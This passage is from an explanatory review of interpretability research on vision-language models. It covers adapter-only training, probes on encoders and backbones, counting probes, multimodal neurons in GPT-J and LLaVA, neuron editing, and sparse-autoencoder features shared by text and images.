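They repeated this on three smaller collections, with 50 passes through each. Accuracy rose from 5.9 to 97.6 percent for flowers, from zero to 90.4 percent for car models, and from 47.1 to 97.5 percent for Caltech101, a collection of mostly everyday objects. All three results were within about a percentage point of the linear classifier's accuracy. Training parts of the backbone as well added at most 0.3 points on these collections and made training unstable on ImageNet.

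The frozen encoder must already have distinguished the classes, since a linear classifier on its output was just as accurate, and the frozen backbone must already have been able to write their names. The model lacked the link between the encoder's distinctions and those names, which the adapter's weights now store. The new accuracy is also higher than the earlier probe's 77.1 percent, so the original adapter caused at least part of the eight-point shortfall.

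Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on captions instead of classification questions. Each caption mentioned the class name, as in one about a guinea pig playing in the grass. After this training, the model's own captions included the right name for 92.0 percent of flowers and 85.4 percent of cars. It seems to be enough for the training data to pair images with text that contains their class names.

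A model that can name an object can't necessarily use the name for anything else. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia pages about the ImageNet classes, such as where a guinea pig comes from, and filtered them into a test of 2,000 questions, each with a photograph. LLaVA answered 38.0 percent correctly before the extra training and 30.6 percent after training on ImageNet alone; guessing would give 25 percent. After training on ImageNet together with its original instruction data, it answered 49.8 percent correctly. The original model answered 55.9 percent correctly when given the object's name in words. The drop to 30.6 percent doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to connect the new names with its knowledge, because training on names alone may have made it worse at following other kinds of question.

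### Four specialist collections

Verma and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5's adapter alone, but concluded that the backbone identifies the visual attributes. They trained the adapter for one pass over photographs of leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases and disasters, with between 4 and 47 classes. For comparison, they trained the adapter and backbone together for one pass over the same photographs.

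They then trained a separate classifier, a small neural network, on the adapter's output. If the adapter had learned to extract the features that distinguish, say, one leaf disease from another, this classifier should have become more accurate.

The table gives F1 scores. For one class, F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the model's uses of a label that are right, with recall $R$, the share of the class's pictures that it finds:

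$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Verma and colleagues averaged this over the classes, so a perfect model would score 1.

| Photographs | What they scored | Before training | Adapter trained | Adapter and backbone trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf diseases | LLaVA's answers | 0.106 | 0.222 | 0.598 |
| | classifier on adapter output | 0.570 | 0.413 | 0.535 |
| Textures | LLaVA's answers | 0.188 | 0.451 | 0.745 |
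| | classifier on adapter output | 0.640 | 0.474 | 0.621 |
| Skin diseases | LLaVA's answers | 0.066 | 0.293 | 0.495 |
| | classifier on adapter output | 0.311 | 0.218 | 0.253 |
| Disasters | LLaVA's answers | 0.517 | 0.623 | 0.795 |
| | classifier on adapter output | 0.750 | 0.603 | 0.724 |

In every case, LLaVA's answers improved and the classifier got worse. Verma and colleagues conclude that the backbone's weights model the attributes, "whether they are kept frozen or undergo updates".

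This can't be true of what the model learned in the adapter-only runs. The backbone's weights did not change, so the adapter's weights must store whatever raised the leaf score from 0.106 to 0.222. Verma and colleagues also suggest that the retrained adapter makes better use of knowledge already in the backbone, which is compatible with this. If the backbone already writes "rust" when it receives certain input vectors, the adapter only has to learn to produce such vectors for rusty leaves.

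The drop in the classifier's score is also hard to interpret. An adapter can't add information about the picture that its input lacks, so the score measures how easily the classifier can identify the classes from the adapter's output. The classifier first averages all the visual tokens, which loses most information about which patch contained what.

In the table, LLaVA scored 0.495 after joint training on skin diseases, while the classifier scored 0.253 on the output of the same adapter. All of LLaVA's information about each picture came through that output, so the output must have contained more than the classifier found. The lower scores after adapter-only training could therefore mean that the adapter discarded useful features, or that it arranged them in a way that suits the backbone but not an average over patches.

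On leaf diseases, the classifier scored 0.570 before this training, more than five times the score of LLaVA's answers. The adapter was already passing on much of the relevant information, but the model wasn't using it. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings on ImageNet, though the two studies describe the adapter's role very differently.

### Why one adapter-only repair worked so much better

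Adapter-only training raised LLaVA to the encoder's level in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but left it far below that level on leaf diseases in the study by Verma and colleagues. The amount of training is probably the main reason. Verma and colleagues had 2,598 leaf photographs and went through their training set once. Zhang and colleagues trained on only about 2,000 flower photographs but went through them 50 times, so the adapter received about 100,000 examples. On ImageNet, it received 1.28 million.

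Training the backbone along with the adapter raised the leaf score from 0.222 to 0.598 in the short runs but hardly helped in the long ones. A model may adapt faster from few examples when training can change 7 billion weights instead of 20 million. Training the adapter alone seems to work about as well after more passes over the data, at least for naming.

Leaf diseases are also harder for the encoder. A classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors scored 0.699 on them, while a linear one identified 98.6 percent of the flowers. The two scores are different measures, but CLIP clearly leaves less room for improvement on the leaves.

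The prompts differed too. Verma and colleagues asked the model to choose from a list of all the class names, shuffled for each example. Zhang and colleagues always asked the same short question, which may have made it easier for the adapter to learn a fixed link from a flower's appearance to its name. The two studies have no set of photographs in common, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed. Training the leaf adapter for 50 passes would be a simple way to test this.

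### Probes at the encoder, the adapter and the answer

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared the stages more directly by training linear probes on the outputs of the encoder, adapter and backbone, and scoring the written answers. Each recognition task had 15 classes, and the prompt listed the possible answers. The table shows the percentage correct for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

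| Task | Encoder probe | Adapter probe | Backbone probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| Bird species | 92.2 | 87.3 | 34.1 | 34.6 |
| Dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The adapter preserved most of the dog-breed information that a probe could extract from the encoder, but only about 20 percent of the written answers were correct, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. As a control, the researchers retrained the probes with shuffled labels on a related model, LLaVA-NeXT. These probes performed at about chance or below on dog breeds, so a probe could not succeed just by memorising arbitrary labels.

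Chandhok and colleagues infer that the language backbone loses the information, but the ImageNet probes found most of it in the backbone's last layer. The results may disagree because the two groups probed different positions. Zhang and colleagues probed the prompt positions, before the model had written anything. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the backbone's output tokens, which seem to be the answer's tokens. If the model has just written "Chihuahua" for a Pekinese, a probe on those tokens will mostly find "Chihuahua". This would explain why the backbone probe and the written answer have nearly the same scores in every row. The information could still be present at the last position of the prompt.

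Both studies connect the problem to training data. Chandhok and colleagues found that only 0.17 percent of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA-1.5's second training stage concern dog breeds. A larger backbone helped somewhat, raising the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT's written answers for dog breeds from 31.0 percent with 7 billion weights to 49.4 percent with 34 billion, but the encoder probe scored about 90 percent with both.

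Relative position is the one concept for which the answers were better than the probes on the encoder and adapter, reaching 74.0 percent with LLaVA-1.5's larger backbone of 13 billion weights. The encoder must supply some evidence of where objects are, or the model couldn't place a dog to the left of a cat more often than chance. The probes average over all patches, which removes much of this evidence, while the backbone receives the patches separately and can compare them. This averaging may explain the low probe scores, which Chandhok and colleagues attribute instead to a weakness of the encoder.

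### When the repair has to be in the backbone

Some visual tasks require more than a better link between appearance and name. One task in *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) is to decide which of four lettered points corresponds to a reference point, and another involves estimating depth. Across the paper's six tasks, the models often answered at close to chance, while a direct readout of their vision encoders did much better.

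Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the backbone degrades the visual information, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder. The second was that the prompt was poorly worded. To improve on ordinary wording, they placed 1, 5 or 10 trained vectors before the input. This helped a little, and most of the benefit came from the first few vectors.

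The third explanation was that the backbone makes poor use of the visual information. The researchers trained the encoder, the adapter and the backbone separately, and training the backbone helped most. It increased attention to the relevant parts of the image and reduced a bias in the multiple-choice answers, which had resembled the choices models make without seeing the image.

This differs from the adapter-only result on ImageNet, possibly because the tasks differ. A model can name a flower if individual patches of petal and leaf push the backbone towards the right word, but to match two points it has to compare their patches. LLaVA's adapter processes each patch separately, so no amount of training will let it make that comparison, whereas the backbone's attention layers can. Fan and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since removing attention between visual tokens hardly affected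 their model's answers to general questions but made it much worse at finding a described object.

The encoder's output thus contains the visual features that identify matching points, but the procedure for comparing them has to be in the backbone's weights. No single part of the model stores its ability to do these tasks.

### How much the backbone can restore

The language backbone can also partly compensate for a weakened encoder. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* with parts of animals and people, such as a horse's hoof or a cat's ear. A patch of brown hair could belong to many parts of many animals, so the model usually needs the rest of the picture to identify the part.

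They used 567 photographs with 2,840 labelled parts and applied the logit lens to the visual tokens covering each part. The score depends on the rank of the right word among the $|V|$ entries in the vocabulary:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank})}{\log |V|}$$

Each part's score was the highest among its patches. The main models averaged about 0.8 or higher. With 32,000 entries, a score of 0.8 puts the right word in about eighth place, so it doesn't mean the model named 80 percent of the parts.

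The researchers then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the picture, in the encoder, in the backbone or in both. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking it in the backbone alone lowered the scores only slightly, while blocking it in both lowered them greatly. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the scores fell at first but largely recovered in the later layers of the backbone.

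Normally, the encoder combines information about a hoof with information about the rest of the horse, and the backbone can use the result. If the encoder's patches lack this context, the backbone can recover much of it from the other visual tokens. Takishita and colleagues didn't retrain the model for this test, so its existing weights must make this recovery possible. LLaVA's second training stage updated the backbone using images as well as text, so the ability may not come from text training alone.

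They also blocked attention in only some of the encoder's 24 layers. LLaVA-1.5-13B recovered almost completely with the last 6 blocked and less with the last 12 blocked. With the last 18 blocked, it did about as badly as with all 24. The more layers they blocked, the later in the backbone the right words appeared. Models with smaller backbones recovered less.

The backbone seems unable to replace what the encoder gains from the exchange between patches in roughly layers 7 to 18. Takishita and colleagues instead interpret the permanent loss as a lack of simple visual features from the encoder's first six layers, but in their own comparison, leaving attention intact in those six layers made almost no difference.

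The experiment suggests that when researchers try to locate a concept by damaging encoder layers, a small effect on the model's output doesn't mean those layers were unimportant, because the backbone may have compensated for the damage. However, the experiment only tested whether the right word ranks highly at a visual token, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers also recovered.

### The right count and the wrong answer

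Counting tasks can also separate what a model represents from what it writes. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, made four sets of pictures with one to nine objects on a white background. They tested two sizes each of InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL, a more recent family.

At each layer, two probes were trained on the last position of the prompt, one to predict the true number of objects and the other to predict the number the model would give. Most probes had F1 scores above 80 percent, except for one that fitted a single straight line to the counts, and those for Qwen3-VL-8B were nearly perfect. Probes for the true count were already close to their best in earlier layers, while probes for the model's answer did best near the final layer. This fits the idea that the model represents the right number before it produces a wrong one.

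A simpler explanation is also possible. All the objects in the pictures had a fixed size and didn't overlap, so the coloured area increases with their number. A probe could learn to convert area into a count even if the model never represents the number seven.

El-Shangiti and colleagues next compared the directions that the two kinds of probe used. For the more complex probes, these were nearly at right angles, which the researchers take as evidence that the true count and the answer depend on different directions. But two complex probes can read the same information with different weights, so the angle alone is weak evidence.

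To test whether the directions affect the answer, they changed the activations of the smallest model, InternVL2-1B. If $y$ is the true count and $\hat y$ the model's answer, they moved the state $x$ at one layer by

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

Here $w_y$ is the probe's weight vector for the count $y$, RMS measures the typical size of the numbers in $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 percent on pictures with objects of different colours and shapes, and by 6 to 8 points on two other sets. Random directions of the same length did not help, and stronger ones made the model worse.

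The experiment is good evidence that the model uses the directions the probe found when it produces a number. However, it doesn't establish that the right count was available in the cases where the model got it wrong. The researchers had to know the true count to choose the direction, and the change pushes the model towards that count whether or not the model had represented it.

A second method did not require the true count. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained a detector to predict from the activations whether an answer was wrong. When it predicted an error, they told the model that its answer was wrong and asked again. Accuracy improved by an average of 5.3 points across all models and sets of pictures. InternVL2-4B had the largest average gain, and on one set it improved from 34.6 to 50.2 percent. On CountBench, a set of real photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 79.9 to 88.6 percent.

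The model could thus find the right number in many of these cases without changing its weights. But asking every question again worked just as well for Qwen3-VL-8B on CountBench, at 89.0 percent, so the gain there came from the second attempt and didn't depend on the detector.

### Do newer models still have the gap?

Newer open models are better at counting. Across the four sets of drawn objects, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 67 to 92 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 24 to 30 percent for InternVL2-1B. It was still less accurate than the probes, which were nearly perfect.

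Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, also found a gap in several recent small models, including Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B. They used a driving simulator to make pictures that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking. They then trained linear probes on every layer of the encoder and backbone and on the adapter's output.

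The probes could detect an object's presence from the middle of the encoder to the end of the backbone. Its orientation was much harder to detect, and no layer had a clear direction for it when the researchers averaged over the whole picture. Averaging the left and right halves separately made orientation readable in some cases, mainly at short distances. This supports the suspicion that ordinary averaging makes encoders look worse at spatial tasks than they are.

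Theodoridis and colleagues found both "perceptual failures", in which a linear probe can't recover the information, and "cognitive failures", in which the probe can recover it but the model still answers incorrectly. But their backbone probes combined the average visual token with the last text position. In some cognitive failures, the information may therefore have stayed in the visual tokens and never reached the last text position, where the model produces its answer.

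Other recent work supports this. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) notes that large multimodal models still classify images less well than smaller encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, and obtains good classifiers from the models' internal features. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) used deep-layer attention to find the relevant parts of an image and masked the rest. This improved answers in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without any training.

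This kind of help doesn't work for every model. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) describes tools that let models mark objects as they counted. With them, one mid-tier model went from guessing to counting fifty dots exactly, but most others did no better or did worse.

The 2026 studies of counting and traffic scenes don't test rare names such as dog breeds, so they don't show whether newer training data have closed the gap that Zhang and colleagues found on ImageNet. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which the developers of the strongest closed models don't give to outside researchers. These researchers can measure how often such a model's answers are wrong, but they can't determine whether its encoder had made the right distinction.

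## Neurons in a text-only language model that respond to images

GPT-J can caption pictures even though the visual tokens it receives from BEIT don't resemble words that describe them, so GPT-J must link the tokens to words internally. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for this link in the neurons of GPT-J's feed-forward blocks. GPT-J was trained only on text and stayed frozen, so its neurons can't have adapted to images. A neuron that responds to pictures of horses and makes the word "horse" more likely in the caption would suggest that part of the concept was already in the backbone.

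### Finding the neurons behind a word

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. To find the ones that matter for a particular picture, the researchers gave GPT-J the picture's 196 visual tokens, followed by the words "A picture of", and let it write a caption. They then took the first noun in the caption, because later nouns depend more on what GPT-J has already written. For each neuron $k$ and noun $c$, they calculated

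$$g_{k,c} = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k}$$

Here $Z_k$ is the neuron's input to the GELU function at one image patch, and $y_c$ is the noun's score before softmax. The derivative measures how fast the noun's score rises as $Z_k$ increases. GELU turns an input of zero into an output of zero, so multiplying the derivative by $Z_k$ estimates how much switching the neuron off would lower the score. A neuron gets a high value only if it responds strongly to the picture and its response raises the noun's score.

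A single backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all the neurons, whereas switching them off one by one would take hundreds of thousands of runs. However, the formula assumes the noun's score changes linearly, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic.

Each neuron contributes little. The study lists the top 20 results for seven example pictures, and the highest value among them was 0.0214. Changing a word's score by that much changes its odds by only about 2 percent.

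### Decoding a neuron that detects horses

To find out what a neuron contributes, the researchers unembedded the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. For unit 2019 in layer 14, the most probable tokens include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

When the picture shows a horse, the linear map converts BEIT's vector for a patch on the horse into a visual token. By layer 14, the residual stream at that position matches the neuron's key, so the neuron activates and adds its vector. GPT-J predicts the next word at the end of "A picture of" rather than at the visual token, so attention in later layers has to carry the neuron's contribution there. The decoded list doesn't account for this step, because it shows which words the vector would favour if it reached the output unchanged.

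Schwettmann and colleagues decoded the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each picture. About half were readable, meaning at least seven of their top ten entries were English words of three or more letters. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10, earlier than the horse neuron.

A list of real words may still have nothing to do with the picture. The researchers checked this on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions and object outlines made by people. The neurons' words had an average CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the lists were shuffled among the pictures. The neurons' score is almost as high as that of GPT-J's own captions, but the study used the best-scoring neuron for each picture. The shuffled lists had the same advantage, so they are the fairer comparison.

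The words decoded from the neurons scored 0.385 on BERTScore, which measured how closely they matched people's captions, and the shuffled lists scored 0.363. Both results indicate a real but modest connection between the pictures and the decoded words.

### Does the neuron respond to the horse?

Each neuron has an activation at every image patch, and these can be arranged as a 14 by 14 map of where in the picture it responds. Schwettmann and colleagues enlarged the maps, kept the areas with the highest activations and compared them with the COCO outlines. If $A$ is the active area and $B$ the object's area, their overlap is

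$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. For all 12 kinds of object tested, the high-scoring neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. In one picture for which unit 2019 was among the top neurons, its own overlap was 0.36, and the average map of the top neurons reached 0.68.

A neuron could also pass this test by responding to whatever object is most prominent. To check for this, the researchers picked ten ImageNet classes and, for each class, found the 20 readable neurons that appeared most often among the top scorers. On new photographs, these neurons were more active for their own class than for the other nine. They must have responded to something about the particular class, although the ten classes were too varied to show whether a horse neuron, for example, also responds to mules.

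### Switching the neurons off

To see whether the neurons affect captions, Schwettmann and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest-scoring neurons for each picture. Switching off 6,400, or about 1.4 percent of GPT-J's neurons, reduced the noun's probability by 80 percent on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

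For one photograph, GPT-J's original caption was "a man and his horse". After the researchers removed the top 100 neurons, it became "the soldiers on the road", and after 400 it was just "the soldiers". Removing 6,400 random neurons left the original caption unchanged.

The method had selected neurons for the first noun, "man", but the horse disappeared from the caption too. The neurons for "man" may have also helped produce "horse", or GPT-J may have stopped mentioning the horse because the caption had begun differently. This example therefore can't show that the neurons were specific to one concept.

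The average result is limited in a similar way, because the researchers chose neurons that appeared to raise the probability of a specific word for a specific picture. Removing those neurons should therefore lower that probability. The experiment confirms that the estimate of the neurons' effects works and that a small share of the neurons has a large effect. It doesn't show whether those neurons represent the object or do something more general that the caption depends on.

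Some captions changed to related concepts. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 neurons were removed and "a tiger" after 3,200, so GPT-J could apparently still use the information that the picture showed an animal.

### What GPT-J brought from text

The horse neuron's key and value were both learned during GPT-J's training on text. The adapter could learn which inputs activate the neuron, but it couldn't change the vector that the neuron adds or the words that this vector makes more likely. The backbone must therefore store at least this link, from an internal state to "horses" and "ponies".

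Schwettmann and colleagues compare the setting to William Molyneux's 1688 question to John Locke about whether a blind person who gained sight would immediately recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. In 2011, researchers found that people whose sight had been restored by surgery didn't at first, but learned to within days. GPT-J also couldn't use BEIT's output until the map had been trained on captions.

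A similar arrangement works with much larger models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), an adapter with about 50 million weights enabled a frozen text-only model with 743 billion weights to score 71.4 percent on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. Recognition in single images stopped improving early as the language models grew, so the additional knowledge in the largest ones seems to have helped mostly with things other than recognition. None of the models could compare several images, a task the training data didn't cover.

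These results show how much a model can do without any image training in its backbone. It's less clear whether the horse neuron represented the concept of a horse before the adapter was trained. The adapter was trained to make GPT-J write the right caption by any means, so it could have learned to activate a neuron that makes the word "horse" more likely but responds to something quite different in ordinary text.

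The example pictures give some reason to take this possibility seriously. One neuron in layer 6 decodes to "herd", "loads", "racing", "herds" and "horses". It ranked fifth for a picture whose other top neurons decode to "cars", "traffic" and "automobile". Perhaps the neuron represents something like transport or racing, which horses and cars have in common.

Other neurons seem even more general. Unit 15864 in layer 9, whose words include "Advertisements" and the fragment "lihood", appeared in the top 20 for five of the seven pictures. Schwettmann and colleagues' test on ImageNet classes included only readable neurons, so it would have missed neurons like this.

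### How this differs from CLIP's neurons

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron and GPT-J's horse neuron are both called multimodal, but for different reasons. The CLIP neuron responded to both pictures and printed words, and CLIP could have learned to connect the two from captions.

Schwettmann and colleagues showed that a GPT-J neuron responds to pictures and makes related words more likely in the output. To pass a test like the one for CLIP, the horse neuron would also have to respond when GPT-J processes sentences about horses without a picture, and respond less to sentences about cows. The researchers decoded the neuron's output but did not report what activates it in ordinary text.

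GPT-J's neurons are more informative about where the concept comes from, because GPT-J and BEIT were trained separately before the adapter connected them. The CLIP neurons are better evidence that different kinds of input can activate a single concept.

### Neurons that choose the word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked at the position where the model is about to write the noun instead of at the image patches. They studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another model that joins an image encoder to a language model. Their score for neuron $i$ and word $t$ is

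$$s_{i,t} = o_i\,(u_t\cdot v_i)$$

where $o_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last position, $v_i$ its output vector and $u_t$ the word's column in the unembedding matrix. Apart from rescaling, this is exactly what the neuron adds to the word's score directly. It excludes any effect through later layers.

The neurons Pan and colleagues found were mostly in the higher layers, and many had very clear meanings. For a picture of a snowy church, LLaVA's top three neurons included one in layer 31 that decodes to "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", and one in layer 34 that decodes to "religious" and "Catholic". For the same picture, Schwettmann and colleagues' method returned neurons that decode to words such as "dex" and "pill". But Pan and colleagues' score measures how strongly a neuron's vector favours the noun, so their method was almost certain to find neurons that decode to it.

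The neurons were fairly consistent from picture to picture. When the captions of five photographs shared a noun, more than 20 percent of the top 100 neurons were the same for all five in LLaVA, and usually more than 40 percent in InstructBLIP. With the earlier method, the overlap was mostly below 10 percent in LLaVA and 30 percent in InstructBLIP. One would expect a high overlap from neurons for a particular visual concept, but also from neurons that help the model write a word such as "church" in any context, since all five captions contain the word.

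Pan and colleagues could also replace one noun with another by editing the neurons' output vectors. To make LLaVA write "horse" instead of "bird", they looked for a small change $\Delta$ to each vector that minimised

$$L = o_i\,(u_{\text{bird}}-u_{\text{horse}})\cdot(v_i+\Delta)+\beta\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

The first term falls as the vector favours "horse" over "bird", and the second penalises large changes. The researchers calculated the edit from a picture of a bird on a beach. After the edit, LLaVA described a picture of a different bird, standing in a puddle, as "a horse in a pond". Its caption for a river without birds didn't change.

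Editing these weights therefore changes the word the model uses for a bird, but probably not what it recognises. After a similar edit, InstructBLIP described a white cat in a tree as "a white computer sleeping in a tree". Only the word for the cat changed, and the information that something was asleep survived. The edited neurons seem to act at the last step, when the model selects a word.

Because LLaVA's backbone also learned from images, these results can't establish which of its neurons were ready after training on text.

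### Erasing the object from the picture

One way to exclude neurons that respond to everything is to compare the same picture with and without an object. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) used this method on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-7B. The researchers erased a bear, for example, and filled in the background. A neuron passed the first stage if its activation at any image patch was sufficiently higher with the bear than without it. The second stage kept only the neurons whose activation times gradient was also high for the word "bear".

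They compared the two earlier methods with their own on 30 kinds of object, adding strong random noise to the same number of selected neurons each time. With a good method, captions of pictures that show the chosen object should no longer name it, while captions of other pictures should still name their objects.

| Method | Where its neurons were | Object missing from caption | Other objects still named |
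|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | mostly earlier layers | 74.6% | 37.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | mostly the last layer | 37.2% | 73.5% |
| Sato and Takagi | middle to later layers | 77.1% | 69.6% |

Neurons selected by the 2023 gradient method were about as important for the chosen object as those from Sato and Takagi's two-stage method, but much more important for other objects. When noise was added to the gradient method's "bear" neurons, MiniGPT-4 wrote a long row of the letter R. When noise was added to the two-stage method's neurons, it described the bear as "a large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping", which misidentifies the animal but still includes its hair and the rocks.

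This is the clearest evidence that activation times gradient also selects general-purpose neurons. However, part of the difference may be due to the neurons' position. Noise in an early layer passes through more of the network before reaching the output, so it can do more damage even if the neurons are no less specific.

The test was also unfair to Pan and colleagues' method, which they designed for the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Sato and Takagi instead averaged the method's scores over the image patches and added the noise there.

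The two-stage neurons weren't perfectly specific either, since about 30 percent of the other objects disappeared from captions. For a bicycle, they included one neuron that decodes to "bi", "cy" and "cycle", but also one that decodes to "ride", "rode", "horse" and "horses". As with the neuron in the car picture, this one seems to link horses to other things people ride. Sato and Takagi set the thresholds for each object by hand and tested only one model, so it isn't clear how well the method would work elsewhere.

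### Do text and images use the same neurons?

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only model trained for mathematics, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They gave the text-only model written arithmetic problems and the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams, and looked for neurons whose removal substantially changed the output. Of the 6,312 neurons that mattered in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5 percent) mattered in both.

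The overlap could come entirely from processing mathematical text, because the study's inputs included each problem's text and the model's own written solution. It is therefore not strong evidence for shared concepts. The study also uses "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include rows and columns of the attention matrices, where most of the shared units were.

Switching off the shared neurons reduced the score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, to zero in all three models that Cui and colleagues tested. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the score less. The models therefore need the shared neurons, but switching off neurons needed for any sensible answer would also reduce the score to zero. The study is good evidence that a vision-language model reuses much of a text model's processing, but it provides little evidence about whether the reused parts include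 a neuron for horses.

A study of sound comes closer to the missing test. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, selected neurons separately from recordings and from written descriptions. For the label "angry", they compared recordings of angry voices with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." For each kind of input, they ranked the neurons by how much more active they were for this label than for the others. The cross-modal neurons are those in both top lists:

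$$S(c)=\mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{audio}}(c)\cap\mathrm{Top}_k^{\text{text}}(c)$$

With lists of 100 or 200 neurons, the overlap was far greater than chance in all three models tested. The overlap was also greater for matching labels than for mismatched ones, such as a dog in a recording and a cat in text, wherever there were enough labels to test this.

The researchers then used text alone to decide how to change these neurons, and applied the changes while a model processed sound. In Qwen2.5-Omni, increasing the activation of the neurons for "happy" made the model report a happy speaker for every silent recording. It did so for 20 percent of the recordings without any change, and for 45 percent with the most effective of five random sets of neurons. Across Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, changing the cross-modal neurons worked significantly better than changing random ones for 35 of 48 labels.

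The third model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, is the most similar to GPT-J because its developers kept the language backbone frozen. In this model, the changes worked for only 7 of 24 labels. Lin and colleagues point out that the model also receives a written transcript when it detects speech, which could counteract the changes. This explanation is plausible for spoken languages but less so for animal sounds, where the changes worked for only 2 of 9 labels.

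A frozen backbone therefore seems able to have neurons that respond to the same concept in text and in another kind of input, but training the backbone on both seems to make these neurons more common or more effective. The three models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

### Features shared by text and images

A neuron that responds to both horses and bicycles may contribute to several concepts, so some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for shared directions instead. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an early success from Anthropic, which found in 2024 that an autoencoder trained only on text had features that also responded to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

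Here the autoencoder had learned only from text, but Claude itself accepts images, and its training could have taught it to represent the bridge similarly in text and in pictures. The finding shows that the finished model uses a common direction for both, but not that this direction came from text.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that text-trained features match images in the late layers of Gemma, as Venhoff and colleagues found, but in no layer of a model built on LLaMA. When the researchers added a training constraint that encouraged a match, it appeared from the first layer. How much images and text share inside a backbone therefore depends partly on how the model learned to connect them.

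Counts of shared features vary for similar reasons. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) examined 5,000 of the roughly 131,000 features of an autoencoder for LLaVA-NeXT's backbone. For each feature, a larger model named what the five pictures that activated it most had in common, and separately did the same for the top five texts. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two names were similar enough.

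They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones. Only 249 features had received both a textual and a visual name, and the number counted as multimodal depends on how similar the two names have to be. A looser threshold gave 223 and a stricter one gave 23. The texts were questions and answers about pictures that the model had just processed, so the activations for the texts could already contain information from the images.

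In an exploratory test on LLaVA-1.5, Olson and colleagues found more agreement between images and text when they started from concepts. For each ImageNet class they examined, they compared the 1 percent of features that responded most to an image of the class with the 1 percent that responded most to text about it. The two groups overlapped for most classes. A model can therefore have few shared features in total and still use some of them for most common objects.

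An autoencoder may also represent a concept such as "zebra" with two features, one for pictures and one for text. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to prevent this by dividing the features into three groups, for images, for text and for both. They trained the shared features to respond to both a picture and its accompanying text. One of these features responded to both pictures of zebras and mentions of them in text.

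The reward makes this method unsuitable for measuring how much the model shares by itself, but the features proved useful. For each object a model mentioned, the researchers took the shared features that the mention activated and calculated what fraction of them the picture had also activated. In 500 COCO samples, this fraction was higher for objects in the picture than for invented ones in all three models tested.

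Liang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer answers with more support from the picture. On one test, the share of answers containing an invented object fell from 52.7 to 18.7 percent. On another, the share of objects present that the model mentioned also fell, from 51.8 to 48.0 percent.

### Steering pictures with text

If a backbone represented pictured and written horses in the same way, a direction calculated from text should change how it describes a picture. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-NeXT. They first calculated a direction from images, by averaging the visual tokens for photographs of each of two ImageNet classes and taking the difference between the averages. When they added a direction towards "pizza" to the visual tokens of a picture of hay bales on a farm, the model described a picnic.

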